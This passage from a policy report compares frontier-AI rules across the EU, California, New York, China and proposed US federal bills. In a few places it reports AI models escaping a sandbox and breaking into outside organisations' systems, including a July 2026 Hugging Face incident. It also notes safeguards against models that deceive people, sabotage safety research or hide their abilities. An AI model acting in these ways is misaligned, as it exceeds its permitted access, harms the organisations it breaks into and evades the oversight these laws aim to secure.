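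Lawmakers were still negotiating in May 2026, and the official text of the amended Act is dated 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. It sets 2 December 2027 as the binding date for one large group of high-risk systems and later dates for others. The change gave 16 more months to companies that had counted on a delay, and those that had spent money to be ready on time gained nothing from doing so.

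For general-purpose models, the EU kept the date on which the duties became binding and delayed only the power to enforce them. It could keep that date partly because the Code of Practice was ready a few weeks before the duties began. The Code is less formal than a harmonised standard, but it set out which documents developers should write and when to deliver them. If the Code had been a year late, companies would have had a strong case for postponing these duties too.

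Postponing a duty is fairer to companies that cannot yet tell how to comply, but it leaves the public without its protection in the meantime. The Commission's original proposal also gave some companies a reason to work slowly, because companies help write the technical standards that had to be finished before a duty could start. The fixed dates in the final text remove most of that incentive, unless companies expect another postponement.

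The Commission is using some of the extra time to produce guidance. Certain users of high-risk systems must assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. Uuk reports that the Commission has published a draft template for these assessments and will take comments until 15 January 2027, more than ten months before the duty begins.

### Arguments for and against the grace year

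Developers needed time to adapt because the Code came out only weeks before the binding date. A fine in the autumn of 2025 would have punished companies for not following guidance they had barely read. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes supervision that year as very cooperative and writes that the AI Office now expects companies to have used the time to prepare their documents.

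The AI Office needed the time as well. It began looking for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024, but the post was still empty in April 2026. By December it had filled the post and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Commission says the year of dialogues also gave it information and improved developers' practices. This is plausible, but there is no public record of what changed.

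Critics can argue that a year was a long time to delay enforcement, given how much happened in it. Mythos Preview, Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 all launched during the grace year, before the powers began, and the break-ins at outside organisations also happened in that period.

The AI Office was also short of staff when enforcement began. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in its AI safety unit. Soares reports that the unit had 38 when enforcement began, and that the Commission had proposed another 38 for the whole office, subject to the 2027 budget. A small team has to rely heavily on what developers report about themselves. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three non-profits asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including figures for computing power and test results.

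The case for waiting is much stronger for fines than for access to information. The EU could have let the AI Office demand documents and test models from August 2025, and waited a year before fining companies for poor risk assessments. Officials could then have demanded the missing training-data summaries and, in April, tried to establish whether the Act applied to Mythos Preview. This would have required the law to include, from the start, a penalty for refusing to answer, and the AI Office to hire people sooner.

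The EU's experience with large online platforms suggests that earlier enforcement powers need not lead to hasty punishment. The platforms' main duties under the Digital Services Act began in August 2023. Christoph writes that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, and against several other companies later, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. The comparison has limits, because the Commission had more staff for that law and long experience of competition cases. But it did not need a year without enforcement powers to give companies time to adjust.

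## California and New York laws on safety disclosure at release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became binding on 1 January 2026, and the state's Attorney General could sue over breaches from that day. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, becomes binding on 1 January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model no later than the day it launches, but neither requires approval before launch.

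### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the text of the statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties and all fines apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

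A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and then follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use. SB 53 lets the company decide how much danger is acceptable and how good a safeguard must be. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could therefore change a threshold, launch a model the next day and tell the public four weeks later.

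The report on a new model is due "before, or concurrently with" its deployment. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This definition mostly settles whether a limited preview counts as deployment. If GPT-5.6 was above the computing threshold and the companies in its preview mainly wanted to use it, OpenAI's report was due when the preview began, 13 days before general release. A developer also could not postpone the report by calling a public model "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

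Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers send the office confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a fine, of up to $1 million per violation. Grounds include a missing report, a materially false statement, an unreported incident and a breach of the company's own framework. For the smallest company the statute classes as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, while the EU can fine developers 3 per cent or more. The statute gives officials no part in the release decision, so a company could publish an accurate report describing an alarming risk and release the model the same day, provided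 its framework allowed it.

SB 53's computing threshold may already be too high. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, so the duty to report at release may not have covered some of the most capable models on the market. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but the law was meant to stop the public from having to rely on voluntary disclosure. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

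### The bill Newsom vetoed

California State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a much stricter bill the year before. *SB 1047* would have required developers, before training a model, to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check.

Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have had to take reasonable care over safeguards and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not have released the model. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to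 public safety, fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones.

SB 1047 would also have let developers release models without a license. They would have judged the risk themselves, and their first compliance statement would have been due up to 30 days after release. But the Attorney General could have asked a court to block a launch that violated the bill's ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

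Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to even basic functions. He wrote that any California law had to be based on evidence and science, but agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

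Newsom's objection about size is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. That law also selects models by computing power and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. His point about evidence had more influence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* proposed an approach it called "trust but verify", and the legislature cited the report in SB 53. Politics also mattered. Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of the state's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening over SB 1047.

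Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists late amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, kept assessments of internal use out of public view, and limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm.

### How New York lost its ban on risky releases

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban like the one in SB 1047. The original section, preserved in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required them to put safeguards in place and publish a safety protocol before deployment.

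Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection had merit, since the section did not define how much risk was unreasonable. Instead of defining it, Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, as City & State New York (2025) reported, and legislators won back a few stronger terms. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) listed the ban among the provisions her rewrite removed.

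Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original text was due to take effect on 19 March, so its ban on unreasonably risky releases seems to have been formally in force for eight days before the amendments removed it.

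| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due by release | Risk assessment, test records, safeguards | Published report | Published protocol, test records, safeguards | Published report |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Binding date | None (vetoed) | 1 January 2026 | 19 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

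The final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions and timing for reports. Frameworks must describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and people to contact. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

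New York's most useful addition is a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules and charge developers for its costs. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November it had opened registration, and the state's Attorney General had announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

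### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the company's first model to reach the High cybersecurity level in its Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of violating that framework, and therefore the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that the framework called for extra safeguards at this level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have those safeguards.

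OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the report published with the model. OpenAI had found no such autonomy in its tests, though it also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

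The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no fine or lawsuit over the launch is publicly known. Such a case would be hard to win if the framework is ambiguous. The Midas Project was still right that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, whichever reading of the wording is correct. OpenAI explained the rule on launch day, so outsiders learned what it meant only after the company had applied it.

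SB 53 helped in this case. Without a published framework and report, the Midas Project would have had little to compare, and without the law, a mismatch between the two would have been only a broken promise. But the law also gives companies a reason to write vague commitments, because a company can be fined for breaking a precise commitment but can argue that it didn't break a vague one.

### Incidents the law did not reach

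According to Pho, California said the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI models under test took more than 17,000 automated actions, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

Under California's statute, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, except during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception more broadly, as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception, so the exception may not have applied. The state would still have needed to show both deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk.

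Mission Local reports that SB 53 also missed incidents, disclosed later, in which models from Anthropic and Meta entered other organisations' systems. In July, Wiener told KQED that the law was still strong, but by September he was arguing that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that the legislative session was almost over. When the next session opened on 7 December, legislators introduced several bills, including AB 1. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed AB 1 as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been.

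### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the order relies mainly on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding.

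An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override one. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and SB 53 took effect on schedule. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The order may still have discouraged other states.

Congress is the greater threat to these laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Under SB 53's own terms, federal law prevails where the two conflict. Wiener has suggested using SB 53 as the national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible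 Innovation opposes this idea in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), mainly because the law has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### Whether disclosure produces standards

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the dilemma behind the case for disclosure. Legislators who write rules too early may entrench bad policy, but waiting too long leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules. Companies publish their thresholds and results, outsiders compare them, and the better practices become normal. SB 53 encourages this by requiring each company to explain how its framework incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". Legislators can later require practices that have become common. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus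 on published safety frameworks is emerging across several states' laws and bills.

However, that consensus is about publishing the frameworks, not what they should contain. Brookings observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claimed to do. Such a law can stop a company from quietly abandoning a practice, which is useful when competition is fierce, but it does less to establish how many hours of jailbreak testing are enough.

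The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* proposes judging the law by the value of the information it produces, which is a fair test. The first year's result on incidents is poor. The most important evidence about models escaping control came from companies that chose to disclose it and from a victim that detected the attack. The public will learn little even from mandatory incident reports. CalMatters (2026) points out that the state's first annual report, due in 2027, will be anonymised, so readers will not know which models were involved. Confidentiality protects security details and may encourage candour, but it also prevents the comparison between companies that is supposed to produce standards.

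### Reports that arrive on launch day

Under both laws, developers can publish the required reports as late as the day of release, as with a launch-day system card, so outside experts may have no chance to object beforehand. This matters most for open-weight models, which the developer cannot recall.

The deadline has some effect before launch, because a company must do an assessment before it can summarise it, and managers who may have to defend a statement to the Attorney General have a reason to check it. The objection is also weaker for hosted models released in stages, since the report is due when the preview begins, before the wider release.

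A fixed gap of, say, two weeks between a model's safety report and its general release would give outsiders a chance to respond before launch. It would also delay useful products and alert rivals to upcoming models. A company could still launch on schedule despite severe criticism, because neither state can make it postpone the release. The gap would be most useful for open-weight models and for any model that reaches a level the company's own framework treats as especially dangerous.

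New York could try a milder version without new legislation. Its office is allowed to consider additional reporting requirements, so it could ask for a confidential copy of each report before launch. Officials could then question a weak assessment while the developer still had time to fix it, but the legislature would almost certainly have to grant any power to hold back the model.

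## China's security assessment before public launch

Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot, image generator or similar service has had to assess the service's security and file the service with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, makes the final decision. A developer may have to wait months to launch in China, whereas in California and New York it can launch a model the same day it publishes the required report. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counts 1,245 services that had completed a filing by 31 October 2026.

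The Chinese word for "security" here, *anquan*, also means "safety". In practice the assessment mostly covers what a service writes, what data its developer used and how it treats users, and has little to do with hacking or weapons. But it has run for more than three years, so it provides evidence about approval before release that American and European lawmakers do not have from their own systems.

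### How a filing became an approval

Seven Chinese national agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, three months after publishing a draft. The measures require providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms. That rule gives a company 10 working days after it starts a service to file, so on paper the launch could come before the filing.

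Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 and describes two procedures that regulators used in practice. The old algorithm filing was largely a formality. Companies with public chatbots or image generators also had to complete a new "large model" filing, in which officials tested the model, often several times, before it could go online. One lawyer said that the practice had started first and formal law-making might follow.

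Scholars have disagreed about whether China's pre-launch security assessment is a form of licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan thought regulators were treating registration like a licence, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. For public chatbots, Sheehan's argument is stronger, because a company that cannot launch without an official's acceptance effectively needs a licence.

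### The steps of a filing

The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out six steps:

1. The company notifies the provincial internet regulator and gets the filing form.
2. It prepares its documents.
3. It assesses its own service, writes the reports and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits everything to the provincial regulator.
5. The provincial regulator reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model passes, the case goes to the CAC. If not, the company changes the documents or the model and resubmits.
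6. The CAC repeats the review and issues a filing number, or the company has to file again.

The documents a company must submit include the assessment report, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It must also supply accounts with its additional content filters on and accounts with them off, so officials can see how much of a service's good behaviour comes from the model and how much from the filters. American and British government testers often get similar access, but only because developers agree to it.

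The Measures set no deadline for a decision. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian studied more than 6,000 registry records and estimated that review usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for a service that uses an existing one. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, filings of new services surged about three months later and filings of new models about six months later. These delays roughly match Qian's estimates.

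Apps that simply call an approved model can register with the local regulator instead of submitting an assessment report. By the end of October 2026, 955 had registered.

A company that breaks the rules can receive a warning, an order to correct the fault or, in serious cases, a suspension. For foreign services, the CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures". *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023) reports that a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, because the apps lacked permits that existing rules required.

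### A standard that came after the first approvals

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 August 2023 | The Measures take effect |
| Late August 2023 | Eight companies and institutions open approved services to the public |
| October 2023 | A standards committee publishes a draft of the technical requirements |
| 29 February 2024 | The committee publishes the final version |
| 25 April 2025 | The government issues a national standard based on it |
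| 1 November 2025 | The national standard takes effect |

Asian Legal Business names Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime among the first eight companies approved. TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards, had already included the 31 risks on which the tests are based in its October draft, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. Regulators may have given the first applicants a similar list in private, but the public cannot tell what tests those services had to pass. Unlike the EU, which had its Code of Practice ready before enforcement began, China was approving services six months before it had final technical requirements.

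### Question banks and pass rates

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) sorts the 31 risks into five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

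A company writes its own test questions, updates them at least monthly and draws random samples from them. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard, kept the same numbers:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent free of all 31 risks |
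| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5 per cent |

The last test includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether.

The first two pass rates are averages, which is a weakness. The question bank can have as few as 50 questions on terrorism and extremism, or 2.5 per cent of 2,000. A model could get all of them wrong and still pass comfortably if it did well on the rest. The refusal test can have as few as 20 questions on each risk, or 4 per cent of 500, which is also within the permitted margin. An average may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but a regulator would need a separate limit for help with a weapon.

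The standard also bars a company from training on any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 items of training data, at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. Users must be able to easily stop the company from training on what they type, for example through an option no more than four clicks from the main screen.

These limits are less strict than they appear. Under the 2024 document, a company could assess itself, report that it did not meet a requirement, and attach a plan for meeting it later. The 2025 standard puts the refusal rates and question banks in an appendix marked "for reference", although the 90 per cent rule is in the main text. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, thought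 it unclear whether regulators could enforce the stricter parts amid fierce competition.

A Chinese developer can read which subjects the test covers and the score needed to pass, but not the questions. The White House has published less about its own review framework. Chinese officials' own tests are less transparent. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content is the top priority, but no official account describes what the CAC or its contractors try when they test a model.

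### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

The list of 31 risks does not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model that explained how to culture a pathogen would probably fail under terrorism, national security or the general heading for illegal content. But the test examines a model's written answers to questions. It does not require testing whether the model can attack a simulated network, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, or measuring how much it helps a novice in a laboratory. A model with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview could pass if it answered the question bank acceptably.

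The 2024 document told companies to watch for AI that could deceive humans, copy itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. The instruction came with no test, and the 2025 standard dropped it.

Chinese officials are still concerned about these dangers. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, warns about losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A draft standard would also grade AI applications into five security levels, assigning each application the strictest level that applies to it (China Briefing). Regulators could use the grades to require harder tests for riskier products. However, the draft grades applications, while a skill such as exploit-writing belongs to the underlying model and is present wherever that model is used.

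### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 document required a company building on someone else's model to choose one already on file. Geopolitechs reports that the draft national standard dropped this requirement after industry objections, freeing companies to build on foreign open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3. The final standard also omits it.

The standard added rules for models that run on a phone or other device. The device must screen the model's answers and download updated keyword lists when it connects to the internet. Apple Intelligence got approval in July 2026. Tate (2026) reports in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* that Apple will work with Baidu and Alibaba.

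New rules for AI companions took effect that month. They cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction with a simulated personality, and ban them from encouraging emotional dependence (Guo, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*). A provider must send the provincial regulator an assessment in certain cases, including when it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users (Zhang and Cai, 2026, *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*). Most companies reach those numbers only after launch, so assessments triggered by user numbers will often follow the release.

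### What falls outside the rule

The April 2023 draft would have covered more of companies' own work. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) explain in *平衡与发展* that the final Measures exclude research and internal use if the company does not offer the service to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore use its most capable model to help build the next one without filing anything.

The Measures apply less clearly to business services. They count access through an API as a service, so selling to other companies does not automatically exempt a provider. Qian found that a tool built for a single client does not appear in the registry, while Bit Wise heard that regulators had asked for filings on some business-only products.

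The Measures contain no rule on publishing weights. Whoever offers a service to the mainland public has the duty to file. DeepSeek therefore appears free to post a model's weights for anyone to download, while a Chinese company that puts the same model into a public chatbot has to file or register. This means the review can come after the weights are published, which the developer cannot undo.

New versions of a model also mostly avoid official assessment. Under the national standard, companies should reassess a model themselves after an important update, but the registry lists model families, not individual versions. Qian notes that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry. R1 has no filing of its own, even though its release set off a rush of filings by other companies.

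### Whether approval slowed developers

Filings have become much more frequent. The earlier counts below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Date | Services filed | Average new filings a month since the previous date |
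|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 20 (during 2024) |
| June 2025 | 439 | 23 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 46 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 64 |

Officials approve 64 services a month, so approval is routine for some applicants. The review may still be substantive, because the total counts a service that officials sent back three times the same as one that passed at once. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, but adjusts its model and tries again, perhaps for a long time. The government publishes only the approvals, so outsiders cannot calculate how many companies gave up.

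Local governments also want models to be approved. Qian reports that Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward for filing a model from 2 million yuan to 5 million (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and that dozens of cities offer similar rewards. The first review happens at the provincial level, in regions that compete for AI companies. There is no evidence that these incentives have led any office to relax its tests, but they are poor incentives for a safety check.

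A wait of two to five months is long in an industry that releases new models every few weeks. Yet Chinese developers produce many of the world's strongest open-weight models, so the system has plainly not crippled them. This is weaker evidence for requiring approval than it seems, because a leading developer mostly waits once, for the first model in a family, and can publish weights or launch abroad in the meantime. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would have to examine each major version, and China's experience does not show how much that would slow developers.

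Foreign companies seem to have had a harder time getting approval. They had registered only 0.5 per cent of the tools in Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. According to the Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025), the first foreign company's model to get approval in Beijing, in November 2025, was a Mercedes-Benz car assistant that drew on a model from ByteDance's Douyin. Apple Intelligence got Chinese approval 21 months after its United States launch in October 2024. Apple also needed local partners, so the review may explain only part of that delay.

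### How far the lesson carries

China has shown that a government can review hundreds of AI services each year before they launch, using published pass marks and a lighter process for simple apps. This is evidence against the claim that any approval system would halt the industry. China's review times are a much weaker guide to how long it should take to review a frontier model, because marking answers is quicker than searching for jailbreaks. However, an American or European regulator concerned only with frontier models would have a few dozen to examine each year, rather than several hundred.

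The legal setting differs even more. Chinese regulators can hold a service back with no fixed deadline and no public record of the refusal. They also turned a short filing duty into an approval system without a new law, which will worry anyone who fears that a narrow safety power would grow. In the United States, a rule for judging chatbots by their political answers would almost certainly fail on free-speech grounds. A test of whether a model can take over a computer network would be easier to defend in court, and proposals in Congress for approval before release focus on dangers of this kind. Such a law could still borrow China's requirement to give officials two accounts before launch, one with the filters on and one with them off, without adopting its list of forbidden subjects.

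## Proposed US laws on testing or approval before release

No US federal law requires a developer to have a frontier model tested or approved before release, but members of Congress have proposed several that would. The proposals differ most on whether a developer could release a model on schedule if its safety were still unresolved. The MONITOR Act would make the developer wait for approval, while a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would allow the release unless a judge had ordered the developer to stop.

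### Where the proposals stand

| Proposal | Main backers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Referred to a Senate committee on 29 September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Introduced on 23 July 2026; Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support |
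| AI Kill Switch Act | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Introduced in the House |
| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | Leaked on 16 October 2026; the company has promised changes |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Discussion draft released on 2 December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Introduced on 3 December 2026 |

None of these proposals is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the original FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. As of mid-September, none of eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

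Bills that have not become law expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control, and the texts may well change.

### What each bill would require

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the oldest of the six, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the bill would keep an advanced system off the market until it met the required safety criteria. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the programme, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

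Ninety days is a short time to write criteria for systems that nobody fully understands. According to the bill's purposes section, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the programme should give Congress the evidence it needs for later oversight. So developers would have to pass tests while the government was still using those tests to learn what to require. The bill covers only systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Based on figures Anthropic disclosed in December, that threshold would have excluded most of the Claude models the company released in 2026.

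Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up full licensing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to establish evaluations for advanced models, and would let the government block a dangerous model. Only MONITOR would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that check a developer's models and practices, would do the testing.

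Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models both before staff used them and before the public did. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

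The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version already leaned towards disclosure. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists its main duties as safety frameworks, reports on new models and incident reports, alongside a licensing system for the private verifiers. The July version also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model, including one used only by the developer's own staff. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the Act "a visibility bill at heart", but one with strong enforcement powers.

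Anthropic's draft also relies on outside evaluators, but they would only have to register with the Commerce Department. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the evaluators could certify themselves, and that Commerce could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Commerce would have to petition a federal court to block a model.

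| | If nobody has acted by launch day | Who sets the safety standard | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer must wait | The new regulator in Commerce | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | The developer can release a model that meets the standards | Government | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The developer can release | No binding federal standard | Independent verification organisations |
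| Anthropic's draft | The developer can release | No federal standard | Evaluators who certify themselves |

The AI Kill Switch Act has no approval step, but it would make developers build a shutdown system before they need one. The bill would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down, report incidents and keep forensic records of what went wrong, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* (Office of Rep. Lieu). Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, argues that brakes are the reason cars go fast. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a training job in September, which suggests that even a leading company may not build a good shutdown system until an accident prompts it to. Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a kill-switch bill in the Senate that same month, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI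 kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

### When the duties would start

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in under five months, so several generations of models could come out before the standards applied.

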